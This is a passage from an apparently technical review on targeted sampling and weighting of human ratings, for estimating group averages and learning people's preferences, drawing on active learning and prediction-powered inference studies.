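The results also depend on how the developer draws the sample and averages the ratings. The table compares five methods on the example bank, each with 200 ratings. "Separate draws" means each draw has a 57% chance of picking an agreed scenario and a 43% chance of picking a disputed one, so the number of each varies by chance.

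| Method | Expected average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, plain average | 3.92 | 0.069 |
| Exactly 114 and 86, plain average | 3.60 | 0.074 |
| Separate draws, weighted, divided by the number of draws | 3.92 | 0.168 |
| Separate draws, weighted, divided by the sum of the weights | about 3.92 | 0.059 |
| Exactly 114 and 86, weighted | 3.92 | 0.049 |

When each scenario is drawn separately, agreed scenarios have a weight of 1.40 and disputed ones a weight of 0.47. If the sample happens to include 104 agreed scenarios instead of the expected 114, the weights add up to only 191. Dividing by 200 then gives an average of 3.69, while dividing by 191 gives 3.87. Dividing by the sum of the weights is slightly biased in small samples but far less noisy. Fixing the number of agreed and disputed scenarios in advance avoids the problem.

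Farquhar and colleagues prove that weighting can also reduce noise. If the probability of drawing each item were exactly proportional to its loss, the weighted estimate would be exact, however few items the developer labelled. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a model often makes its largest errors where it is uncertain, so sampling uncertain items can come fairly close. Disagreement among raters is not a similar guide to their average rating. In the example bank, the scenarios with the higher chance of selection have the lower ratings, which is why the estimate from separate draws is so poor when the developer divides by the number of draws.

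Weights that suit one estimate can be poor for another. Suppose someone uses the same sample to estimate something unrelated to disagreement, such as how long people think the replies are. If those ratings have the same mean and spread in both strata, the equivalent number of uniform ratings is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The split of 114 and 86 is then about as precise as 164 uniform ratings, and the split of 20 and 180 is about as precise as 31. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates a way to estimate the accuracy of an actively sampled evaluation while it is running, which a developer could use to notice such losses before the budget runs out.

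### What weighting leaves uncorrected

The weights recover the average over the bank, but the bank itself may not match real questions. Suppose 20% of the scenarios in the bank divide people, but only 4% of real questions do. With the same means as before, the average over real questions would be 4.14 instead of 3.92, and the gap between the two groups would be 0.06 instead of 0.3. The developer could correct this by estimating how common each kind of question is in real traffic, if the bank contains some of each. Chen and colleagues' bank contains no unguided conversations, so its ratings alone aren't enough for this correction.

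Weighting the scenarios doesn't correct for unrepresentative raters. Kirk and colleagues included census-representative samples from the UK and the US in PRISM, which helps with this problem but not with the tilt towards controversial prompts. Where the raters aren't representative, a developer can also weight the raters. Suppose 30% of a group's members are over 60, but only 10% of its raters are. If older members give the refusal a 4 on average and younger ones give it a 3, the raters' average is 3.1 and the group's is 3.3. Counting each older rater 3 times and each younger one 0.78 times brings the raters' average to 3.3. For a targeted sample, the developer multiplies the rater's weight by the scenario's weight to get the weight for each rating.

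*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) tested a similar correction by replicating some annotations so that the pool matched the population. Models of offensive language performed worse when trained on annotations from unrepresentative annotators, and the adjustment improved their calibration without new annotations. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data. The method requires knowing which characteristics affect both people's willingness to take part and their answers. If the people who join paid studies are unusually comfortable with technology, matching them to the population by age will not correct for that difference.

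Weighting also does little to reveal disagreement that the predictor misses. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scenarios concern a dispute that was absent from the predictor's training data, and they are wrongly placed in the stratum where people are expected to agree. If that stratum gets 114 ratings, there is about a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the 20, and if it gets only 20 ratings, the chance rises to about 60%. The weighted group average is still correct over many repeated samples, but any single sample may miss the dispute entirely. Even if two or three of the scenarios are sampled, a single rating on each can't show that people are divided. A developer could spend part of the budget on a uniform sample with several raters per scenario, partly to find out what the predictor misses.

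### Disputes that fade with more raters

A developer without a reliable predictor of disagreement may have two people rate each scenario, then collect more ratings wherever the two differ. Most of the scenarios selected this way can be ones where the first two raters differed only by chance.

Suppose that on 800 of the 1,000 scenarios, 90% of a group would accept the reply and 10% would reject it, while on the other 200 the group is evenly split. Two random raters will disagree on 18% of the lopsided scenarios and half of the evenly split ones. Selecting the scenarios where they disagree therefore gives 144 lopsided and 100 evenly split scenarios, so on most of the selected scenarios 90% of the group agrees. Two new raters would disagree on only 31% of the selected scenarios, compared with 24% of the whole bank. The selection does find more disagreement than a random sample would, but much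 less than the 100% rate between the first two raters.

Selecting the scenarios that split an initial five raters three to two works better. About 190 scenarios qualify. The whole group is evenly split on two thirds of them, and two new raters would disagree on 39%.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected data that show both real and accidental splits. In this task, people read a short context and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues took about 3,100 examples from two datasets where only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label, and collected 100 new labels for each. One example described a woman on a bench wearing headphones and stated that she was listening to music. Three of the original annotators had called the statement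 correct and two had chosen "neither", but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neither". Another three-to-two example, about a person gliding with a parachute, split 50–50 in the new labels.

The majority label changed in 25% of the examples from one dataset and 32% from the other. But much of the disagreement was real. The selected examples from the first dataset had an average entropy of 0.80, compared with 0.31 in a pilot of 100 examples on which all five original annotators had agreed. Entropy rises as labels become more evenly spread. These averages don't show whether the selected examples looked less divided than before. Some of the label changes may also reflect the new annotators, since Nie and colleagues blocked people who did badly on easy examples. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined 450 of the relabelled examples and found that some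 had a single clear label by an 80% threshold, while others remained divided.

To measure how divided the selected scenarios are, a developer should discard the ratings used to select them and use new ones. To estimate a group's average, the developer should do the opposite and use only the ratings collected before selection. Suppose three quarters of a group give a reply a 5 and one quarter give it a 1, so the true mean is 4. The developer collects two ratings and adds eight more only if they differ. If the developer averages all the ratings on each such scenario, the expected result is 4.3, because the developer collects no more ratings when the first two both happen to be 5. Averaging only the first two ratings, which every scenario receives, gives an expected result of 4.

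### Reasons to leave the sample unweighted

A developer who wants to know how people disagree about particular scenarios may not need a group average. Once several people have rated a scenario, their ratings show how the group divides over it, regardless of how likely the scenario was to be selected. If 40% of raters want the chatbot to refuse a request and 60% want it to help, weighting those ratings by the inverse of the scenario's inclusion probability adds no information about that dispute. The developer does need the weights to estimate how common such disputes are.

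The argument for training without the weights rests mostly on experiments. Farquhar and colleagues found that weights did not improve neural networks with roughly 80,000 parameters that classified images of digits and clothing. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel out. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its loss on them look too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the loss look too high. The weights remove only the second error, which can make the network worse.

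Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of network that overfits less, so weighting should have helped if the explanation were right. On their regression datasets, weighting removed the bias from estimates of the loss but barely changed the trained network's performance. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add variance, which offsets the benefit of lower bias. They also argue that the two errors can't cancel in the way Farquhar and colleagues describe, because overfitting adds to a model's error on new data regardless of the selection bias.

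The two papers disagree about the cause, but neither found that weighting improved a neural network. That supports training on a targeted sample without weights, at least as a starting point. Both papers used small networks and data with a correct answer for each example, so a developer training a chatbot on people's conflicting preferences should still compare weighted and unweighted models on a random test set. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting when evaluating a finished model, because training no longer complicates the estimate.

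### Using the ratings again

Developers often keep using rated scenarios after replacing the model they collected them for. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested how well training examples chosen by one model work for training a different one. It used three kinds of model that were standard at the time and compared each result with training on a random sample of the same size. On four text classification datasets, targeted samples beat random ones in 60.9% of comparisons when the same model was used for selection and training, but in only 37.5% when the models differed.

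Training on targeted examples could make a model much less accurate than training on random ones. In one test on customer reviews, a committee of models chose the examples on which its members disagreed most. A different kind of model was 65.2% accurate when trained on those examples and 74.1% accurate when trained on random ones. But targeting did consistently better than random selection at finding the names of people, places and organisations in text.

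Later results with pretrained language models were more encouraging. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023, *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*) tested 72 combinations in which examples selected with BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA were used to train one of the other two. Over a budget of 1,500 labels, the targeted sample did significantly better than a random one in 40 combinations and significantly worse in 17. Without the results from the first 500 labels, those counts were 56 and 5. The three models are closely related, which probably made it easier to reuse a sample than it was for Lowell and colleagues.

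Choosing texts purely by the model's uncertainty gave worse results than random sampling in 11 of 24 cases, while a method that also selected for variety was worse than random in only 2. A developer who expects to reuse a scenario bank might therefore do better to spread the ratings over different kinds of dispute than to choose the scenarios with the highest predicted disagreement, which may cluster on one topic. This evidence is indirect because the experiments targeted a model's uncertainty, not human disagreement.

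Jelenić and colleagues still caution that actively collected data don't represent the original distribution. This matters most when someone reuses the ratings as a test or as evidence about people. Nie and colleagues found that the best models of 2020 were almost perfect on examples where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they didn't, so a test set full of disputes would have made those models look much worse than they were on typical examples. Someone who downloaded the 200 ratings without their weights would calculate a group average of 3.60 and couldn't tell that it should be 3.92. To prevent this, a developer would need to publish the inclusion probabilities with the ratings, along with the full list of scenarios, including the unrated ones.

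## Offline tests of targeting for learning preferences

Published ratings also let researchers test a targeting rule without recruiting anyone. In a replay, they hide the ratings in an existing dataset and reveal only those the rule selects. These studies report that targeting needs up to 70% fewer ratings than the full dataset contains, but random selection often achieves nearly the same reduction.

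### What a replay can show

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 scenarios with ten ratings each. A replay trains a model on a small starting set of ratings, then uses the targeting rule to pick 200 more. It looks those up in the dataset, retrains the model and repeats. A second run picks the same number of ratings at random. Both runs draw on the same people's answers, so apart from chance in the training, any difference between the models comes from the choice of ratings.

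Margatina and Aletras (2023) explain in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that a real comparison would have to repeat the whole process with new annotators for every rule, which few academic groups can afford. Even replays take a lot of computing. Their example of a modest study, with five rules, ten rounds, five datasets and five repetitions, requires training 1,250 models. Researchers therefore rarely tune each model's settings. A developer who runs the process once probably would, and tuning could change which rule performs best.

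In a replay, a rule can also choose only from the stored ratings. In the SPICA bank, each group has two raters per scenario, so a replay can't add a third when the two disagree. Differences between rules shrink as a replay uses up the data, because any two selections of 9,000 ratings from the same 10,000 have at least 8,000 in common. Both limits make targeting look less useful than it might be with new raters.

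Other simplifications make targeting look more useful. Replays treat every rating as equally quick to give, but examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If targeting cuts the number of ratings by 30% and each one takes 30% longer, the developer saves only 9% of the raters' time. Researchers also often balance the starting set between labels, which a developer with no labels couldn't do. Replays also don't account for raters getting tired or quitting after a long run of divisive questions.

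Margatina and Aletras argue that replays might give a lower bound on how well targeting works in practice. One reason to agree is that published datasets have usually been through some selection already, which leaves fewer uninformative items for a targeting rule to skip. But replays also assume that all items take the same time to rate, which overstates the benefit of targeting, so a developer shouldn't count on doing better than a replay.

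Targeting often fails to beat random selection even in replays. Margatina and Aletras describe work by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), who tested eight methods on questions about images. None beat random selection, because the methods kept choosing clusters of unusual examples. Snijders and colleagues (2023) found the same problem when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. After the researchers removed the examples that were hard to learn, choosing by uncertainty matched or beat random selection. A developer studying values can't safely remove such examples, because disagreement between people may be what makes some scenarios hard to learn.

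### Which examples need several raters

Ordinary active learning often requests ratings wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose a model gives a post a 50% chance of being hateful. If every rater would call it hateful, the model would learn a lot from a few ratings. But more ratings wouldn't change the prediction if raters would split evenly, because 50% would already be right.

*Which Examples Should Be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) addresses this problem by trying to match the model's uncertainty to the annotators' uncertainty, so a post is not prioritized for more ratings when both are evenly split. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) reports that this approach improved on training without active selection. To apply the same idea to unrated scenarios, a developer would need to predict how much people will disagree, and those predictions were only moderately accurate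 for offensive posts.

Accepting disagreement in this way leads to different choices than treating it as error. Goh and Mueller (2023) assume in *ActiveLab* that each example has a correct label, so their method collects another rating when the current consensus might be wrong.

Wang and Plank chose raters as well as posts. They trained a network with a separate output for each rater, so it can predict that one person will call a post hateful and another won't. They compared four targeting rules with random choice. Individual entropy selects the post and rater for which the network's prediction of that person's answer is least certain. Group entropy selects posts where the combined prediction for all raters is closest to even. Vote variance selects posts where the predicted verdicts differ most. The fourth rule adds individual and group entropy.

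These rules can favour quite different posts. Suppose the network gives three raters a 95% chance of calling a post hateful and three others a 5% chance. Individual entropy is only 0.29 bits out of a possible 1, because each prediction is confident, but vote variance and group entropy are both at their maximum. If the network instead gives all six raters a 50% chance, individual and group entropy are both at their maximum. Group entropy therefore can't distinguish predicted disagreement from uncertainty about how each rater will vote.

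The replays used two hate speech datasets. In one, six people had each rated all 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. The other had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each rated by at least three of 18 people. On both datasets, the model's accuracy levelled off after about 25 of 90 rounds, when it had used around 30% of the ratings, which is where the 70% saving comes from. Stopping there would leave a developer with a slightly worse model. With vote variance, for example, the F1 score on the majority's verdicts was 52.3, compared with 55.8 after training on all the ratings.

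Targeting had a less consistent advantage over random choice. On the Gab posts, Wang and Plank saw no obvious difference between the rules in how well the network predicted the majority's verdict. On the tweets, group entropy was the best rule for predicting that verdict, but random choice was slightly better at making the network's uncertainty match the raters' disagreement. Individual and group entropy also did well at matching disagreement on the Gab posts. Wang and Plank recommend group entropy because it performed well overall.

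Giving each rater a separate output made a clearer difference. The network's uncertainty then matched human disagreement much better than a single-output network's did. Homayounirad and colleagues found that predicting raters separately was a poor way to spot disputes, but they compared it with training directly on past disagreements. Wang and Plank compared it with a weaker alternative, a network's confidence in its own answer.

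In preliminary tests, Wang and Plank generally got better results by asking all available raters about fewer posts than by asking one rater about more posts, but this may not hold elsewhere. Kadasi and Singh (2023) simulated datasets with different rating budgets and found that training on several ratings per example doesn't always produce a better model than training on one or a few. Similar datasets with the same budget could also benefit by different amounts from extra ratings per example.

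### Asking one rater at a time

In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) got better results by asking one rater at a time, at least on a dataset with many raters per item. Ordinary active learning collects every available rating for each item it selects, whereas their method collects one, retrains the model, and can return to the item later.

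They chose items either at random or by the model's uncertainty, and tried four ways of choosing the rater. The first was random selection. The second picked the person who had most often given the label that was rarest so far. The third picked the person whose previous items were least like the new one. The fourth picked the person whose rated items and labels were least similar to those of the other available raters.

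Their three datasets differ greatly in the number of ratings per item. In DICES, 172 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 990 conversations, with an average of 73 ratings per conversation. In MFTC, 23 people marked 35,000 tweets for moral themes such as care, with about four ratings per tweet. In MHS, about 8,000 people judged 50,000 social media comments on aspects of hate speech, including whether they dehumanised someone, with about three ratings per comment. The table shows the reported reduction in the number of ratings compared with training on the full dataset.

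| Choice of items and raters | DICES | MFTC, care | MHS, dehumanising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, one random rater | 36.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Random items, one selected rater | 30.0–35.5% | 0.4–1.7% | 62.5% |
| Uncertain items, one random rater | 36.8% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Uncertain items, one selected rater | 30.0–38.2% | 1.1–2.5% | up to 7.8% |
| Random items, all raters at once | 0.1% | 0.2% | 60.1% |
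| Uncertain items, all raters at once | 0.1% | 12.7% | 24.7% |

Van der Meer and colleagues based these percentages on the number of ratings used by the point in each run when the model best matched the distribution of ratings on a validation set. The percentages therefore don't show how many ratings each method needed to reach the same accuracy. If a model stops improving after 40% of the ratings and fluctuates randomly after that, its best point could fall anywhere between 40% and 100%. With three runs per method, as in this study, the reported savings of two equally good methods would then differ by more than 10 percentage points about half the time.

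By that standard, the best method's 38.2% on DICES is no better than the 36.8% from choosing items and raters at random. The replay also formed batches in a way that made the choice of items almost irrelevant. The batch size was the smaller of 5% of the available ratings and the number of items in the training set. For DICES, 5% of the ratings was about 2,900, but the training set had only about 790 conversations, so each batch included every conversation. This explains why choosing items by uncertainty gave exactly the same results as choosing them at random for three of the four ways of choosing raters.

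Asking one rater at a time therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ratings on DICES. Each round effectively added one rating to every conversation, and the model performed best after about 46 ratings per conversation instead of 73. This helps a developer who would otherwise have collected 73, but it is weak evidence about a bank with two raters per group.

On MHS, choosing items at random saved 60.1% even when the method collected all of an item's ratings at once, so asking one rater at a time can't explain the saving. The small language model in the study probably didn't need so many comments. Choosing comments by uncertainty needed far more ratings, and the gap is too large to be explained by fluctuations near the best point. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the rule repeatedly selected the same comments to reduce the uncertainty about them, even though the few available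 raters disagreed and further ratings couldn't resolve the disagreement. Baumler and colleagues' approach is designed to avoid this problem.

On MFTC, choosing uncertain tweets and collecting all their ratings saved the most, but only 12.7%, and the model matched the distribution of ratings slightly less well than one trained on the full dataset. On MHS, every method's model also matched the distribution slightly less well, even when the method saved more than 60%. Van der Meer and colleagues think rater selection would have worked better on both datasets if more people had rated each item.

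The choice of rater mattered more for whose views the model learned. On DICES, picking the people least similar to the other raters reduced the model's error for the worst-served tenth of raters from 0.479 to 0.370, compared with training on everything. But the average error for the overall distribution of ratings rose from 0.105 to 0.142. (Both figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when two distributions are identical.)

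Picking unusual raters also made conversations look more divisive than they were. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted conversations into low, medium and high disagreement, and checked whether the ratings collected so far put each conversation in the same class as its full set of ratings. Towards the end of the replay, random rater choice classified 64% of the conversations correctly, compared with 17% for picking the least similar raters. Early on, rules that favoured minority labels had a small advantage because they found dissent sooner. A developer could use such a rule to look for minority views, but would need to choose raters randomly or weight the ratings to estimate how common those views are.

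### Choosing questions and respondents together

A developer can also choose which people to ask based on how well their answers predict everyone else's. Ding and colleagues choose questions by expected information gain and ask one person from each cluster of similar people, so they don't look for predicted disagreement.

The system scores a question by estimating how much each person's answer would reduce the total uncertainty about that person's answers to a separate set of target questions. Suppose a model predicts that someone is equally likely to support or oppose a gun law, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If it also predicts that the person's answer to a question about abortion would make one of those positions 90% likely, the uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits, so the abortion question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits for that person. The system adds up these gains over the group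 and asks the question with the highest total.

To fill in missing answers, Ding and colleagues use a network of links. Each person has links to their demographic categories, such as "age 18 to 29", and to the answers they have given. A neural network gives every person, category and answer a list of numbers and updates each list using the lists it has links to. The probability that person v chooses answer c to a question is

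exp(h(v)·h(c)/τ) / (sum of exp(h(v)·h(c′)/τ) over the possible answers c′),

where h stands for a list of numbers, the dot multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, and τ is a scaling factor that the network learns. If the scaled products for "support" and "oppose" are 1 and 0, the person has a 73% chance of supporting the policy. People who share categories and past answers get similar lists, so one person's answer changes the predictions for others like them.

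The same lists determine the clusters, and the system asks the person at the centre of each. Small clusters therefore supply as many answers as large ones. If there are two clusters, one with 90 members and one with ten, each supplies half of the answers, so a developer would need to weight the raw answers by cluster size to describe the group.

The replays used real answers from three survey datasets. In CES, a US election survey, 3,326 people answered 30 support-or-oppose questions about policy. In OpinionQA, which comes from Pew Research Center surveys, 2,368 people answered 30 questions with three to five possible answers. Twin-2K supplied 40 questions, mostly about economic preferences and decisions. Ding and colleagues trained the system on people from the southern United States and tested it on people from the West. In each trial, the system could choose from 20 questions and predicted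 the answers to five others. The researchers removed people with incomplete answers, so nobody in the replays refused to respond, whereas some people in a new survey would.

The system beat the alternatives on all three surveys, whether it could ask 10%, 30% or 50% of the group in each round. On CES, when it asked 10%, its accuracy was 17.1% higher in relative terms than the strongest alternative's after one question and about 12% higher after four. But the alternatives either didn't fill in missing answers or had a language model do it for each person separately. These comparisons therefore measure the whole system, including how it fills in missing answers, and not only its choice of whom to ask.

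Ding and colleagues also tested the system's parts separately. Choosing questions by information gain consistently beat choosing them at random, and the advantage grew over the rounds. Filling in answers with the network of links made a larger difference than choosing better questions. Filling in answers with a language model alone didn't reliably help and often made the system's predictions overconfident as the rounds went on.

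The table isolates the choice of respondents. It shows accuracy on the target questions after four rounds, with the missing answers filled in.

| Share of people asked each round | CES, random people | CES, selected people | OpinionQA, random people | OpinionQA, selected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.480 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.490 | 0.496 |

Selecting respondents instead of asking people at random improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, but the possible improvement was also small. On CES, accuracy was 0.760 with no answers and 0.806 with everyone's. Asking a random 30% recovered about half of that difference, and asking a selected 30% recovered about two thirds. If accuracy rises steadily between the two budgets, a developer would need to ask about 43% of people at random to match the selected 30%. Selection would therefore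 reduce the number of people asked by roughly 30%, though this estimate depends on very small differences in accuracy.

Most of the benefit went to people whose answers were hard to guess. Ding and colleagues identified the tenth of respondents whose own answers most improved the predictions about them. With no answers, the system was right about these people only 47.7% of the time on CES, which is worse than chance on two-option questions. When half of the group answered, accuracy for these people was 71.4% if the respondents were chosen at random and 78.0% if the system chose them. Demographic guesses seem to fail for these people because their views don't fit their profile. The differences may be somewhat larger than they would be for a new set of people, because Ding and colleagues chose this tenth by how much the predictions improved.

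Ding and colleagues tried simulating several rounds ahead before choosing each question, but this barely changed accuracy across the whole group. They also prove that always choosing the question and respondents with the greatest immediate gain gathers at least 43% as much information as the best possible plan. The proof assumes that an answer is never worth more later in the process than it would have been earlier, and that the system finds the most informative respondents at each step. The working system instead chooses respondents at the centres of clusters.

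A developer who measures disagreement from filled-in answers should use the predicted probabilities. Filling in only each person's most likely answer would hide minority answers, as happens when a language model gives only its most likely label.

### When preferences change or don't fit the model

Replays reuse answers that people have already given, so they can't easily show what happens when someone's preferences change during questioning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and the task was to learn their preferences from up to 50 comparisons.

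In the basic version, a patient might have features such as years spent waiting and number of dependants, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The simulated person multiplies each feature by a weight between −1 and 1, adds up the results and chooses the patient with the higher total. The learning system receives only the choices and estimates the weights from them. Keswani and colleagues measured how often the system correctly predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

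Keswani and colleagues tested two ways of targeting questions and compared both with choosing pairs at random. The boundary method asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The Bayesian method keeps track of many weightings that fit the answers so far and asks the question whose answer should reveal most about which is right.

| Simulated condition | Result compared with random questions |
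|---|---|
| Stable preferences that fit the model | Both methods did better |
| Preferences change, five features | The Bayesian method usually recovered and did better |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | Both methods often did about the same or worse |
| The person uses if–then rules | About the same or worse with few features; the Bayesian method slightly better with many |
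| A few features affect each other's importance | Both methods could do better |
| The system is missing many of the features the person uses | Little difference |
| Errors in close choices | The Bayesian method did better even with many errors; the boundary method only with few |
| Weights vary from question to question | Little difference at almost every level of variation |

Targeting did worst when preferences changed late and there were many features to learn. In one simulation, people switched to using only the feature that had mattered most to them, and in another they adopted entirely new weights, as someone might after accepting different moral principles. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither method had an advantage over random questions, and sometimes both did worse. The methods use earlier answers to choose each new question, so outdated answers lead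 to poorly chosen questions. The methods would eventually recover with more questions, but a developer who could ask many more would have less reason to use targeting.

With five features, the Bayesian method handled changing preferences better. It overtook random questions within another ten questions when people simplified their preferences after the first ten, and within about 20 when they adopted entirely new weights.

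The two kinds of noise had different effects. In one simulation, people had stable weights but made random errors after comparing the totals. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and one patient's total is higher by 0.5, the person will choose the other patient 40% of the time. If the total is higher by 5, which is fairly typical with five features, this happens less than 1% of the time. The boundary method looks for near-ties, so it probably collects many of these unreliable answers. This may be why its advantage disappeared when the errors became large.

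In the other simulation, people drew slightly different weights for every question. They could then choose either option even in a comparison that would normally be easy, and targeting gained almost nothing. Whether targeting is worthwhile therefore depends on which kind of noise is responsible, and a developer can't tell that only from how often people contradict themselves.

Human data give the simulations some support. Keswani and colleagues describe a study by Boestler and colleagues (2024) in which people made 60 kidney allocation decisions in each of ten daily sessions. Some comparisons were repeated in every session, and for certain ones, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. These reversals were more common when people found the comparison difficult, which resembles errors in close choices. But many participants gave the features noticeably different weights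 from one session to the next, which is closer to the conditions where targeting gained little or did worse. A developer who questions each person only once may face less of this instability, but the answers may describe only how that person felt that day.

Some of these problems have technical remedies, such as giving early answers less weight or allowing for features that affect each other's importance. Keswani and colleagues point out that most such changes require knowing in advance how people's preferences will depart from the model. A small pilot that repeats some questions and checks whether the model predicts new answers could provide some of that knowledge.

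Their results also concern learning one person's preferences at a time. A developer studying a group could face a similar problem if the first few respondents are unusual, because the system would choose later questions to suit those respondents' views. Starting with randomly chosen questions and respondents would reduce that risk.

Researchers have used targeted questions with real people, for example to learn how survey participants would prioritise COVID-19 patients (Johnston and colleagues, 2023). Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both targeted and random comparisons, which would show whether the advantages of targeting in their simulations hold when people are actually indecisive. They also suggest testing targeting against a fixed list of questions that were informative about earlier participants. Such a list would be a stronger baseline than random questions,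 and simpler for a developer to use than targeting because it doesn't have to change after every answer.

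## Offline tests of targeting for estimating group averages

In those replays, targeting reduced the number of ratings needed to teach a model people's preferences. Researchers have also used replays to measure how few ratings a developer needs to estimate an average. In these studies, a language model or other predictor rates every item cheaply, and researchers use a smaller number of human ratings to correct the predictions. Targeting directs human ratings to the items the model is likely to get wrong, which aren't always the ones people disagree about.

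### Correcting a language model's ratings

Prediction-powered inference combines ratings from a language model and from people. The model rates every scenario in the bank, and people rate a random sample of the same scenarios. The developer subtracts the model's average rating on the sample from people's average, and adds the difference to the model's average for the whole bank. If the model's average is 3.5 over 1,000 scenarios, and people's ratings average 0.4 points higher than the model's on the 200 they rate, the estimated group average is 3.9.

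This estimate is unbiased however wrong the model is, because the sample is used to measure the model's bias. The model's accuracy affects only the precision. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 200 of them has a standard error of 0.085. When the model is used, the standard error depends on how much the model's errors vary. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.057, which is as precise as 450 human ratings alone. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, using the model makes the estimate less precise, equivalent to only 128 human ratings alone. Power tuning protects against this by multiplying the model's ratings by a number between 0, which ignores the model, and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

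Leaving out the correction is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared corrected and uncorrected estimates on several real tasks. The confidence intervals from uncorrected predictions missed the true value every time. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the corrected intervals and found them valid.

### Sampling where the model errs

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, replaced the random sample with a targeted one. Let f be the model's rating of a scenario, r a person's rating, π the scenario's inclusion probability and N the number of scenarios in the bank. The estimate is

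(1/N) × (sum of f over the whole bank + sum of (r − f)/π over the rated scenarios).

Dividing by π is inverse probability weighting, applied here to the model's errors.

The estimate is most precise when each scenario's chance of selection is proportional to the model's typical error on it (the square root of the expected squared error). This is Neyman allocation with the model's error in place of the standard deviation. If the typical error is 0.5 points on 80% of the scenarios and 1.5 points on the rest, targeting needs about 25% fewer ratings than uniform sampling with the same model.

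Zrnic and Candès found savings of about that size in three of their four replays.

| Quantity estimated | Ratings saved against uniform sampling with the model | Ratings saved against uniform sampling without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's political messaging | about 25% | over 85% |
| Approval of Trump's political messaging | about 25% | over 70% |
| Link between age and income in census data | over 60% | about 80% |
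| Link between two properties of proteins | 20–25% | over 75% |

For Biden, a study that needed 1,000 answers without a model would need about 200 with a model and random sampling, and about 150 with a model and targeting. Most of the reduction came from the model's predictions. The model was trained on half of the survey's answers, which aren't included in these counts, so a developer with no past ratings probably wouldn't do as well.

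When Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten answers, targeting could do worse than uniform sampling. When they updated the model after every 100 new answers, targeting needed about 30% fewer answers than uniform sampling for Biden and about 35% fewer for Trump. But the uniform version kept using the original model, so some of that reduction came from better predictions rather than better targeting.

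A poorly trained model can be confidently wrong about a scenario, which then has both a large error and a tiny inclusion probability. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing the targeted probabilities with uniform ones, in equal parts by default when they update the model during data collection.

### Trusting the model's own confidence

A developer without past ratings can ask a language model how confident it is in its labels. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label each text and give the probability that its label was right. As human labels came in, they trained a predictor to estimate the model's squared error from its stated confidence. They sampled texts for human labeling in proportion to the square root of the predicted error, and used power tuning in the final estimate.

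They tested this on about 5,500 online requests labelled for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles labelled for political leaning. For all five quantities they estimated, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels to reach the same precision as human labels alone. The table shows the gain in effective sample size from 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels gave an estimate as precise as 650 labels would give without a model.

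| Quantity estimated | Targeted by confidence | Random sampling with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement about global warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The comparison overstates the benefit of targeting, because the random version had no power tuning and gave the model's labels full weight. In one test on the global warming headlines, adding a lot of noise to the confidence scores lowered targeting's gain only from 43% to 41%, while the random version stayed at −3%. Gligorić and colleagues explain that power tuning still makes good use of the model's labels when the confidence scores carry no information. For the two politeness effects, sampling depended on confidence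 and also favoured texts whose wording mattered most to the estimate.

Of the quantities tested, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles are the most like a group average. For these, targeting needed only about 7% and 2% fewer labels than random sampling that also used the model, and power tuning could account for some of that difference. With the weaker GPT-3.5, targeting needed about 11% and 10% fewer.

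In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) reused GPT-4o's labels and confidence scores but sampled texts in proportion to the uncertainty implied by those scores, without first training an error predictor. This often gave very imprecise estimates because the model was overconfident, so some texts had tiny inclusion probabilities and enormous weights.

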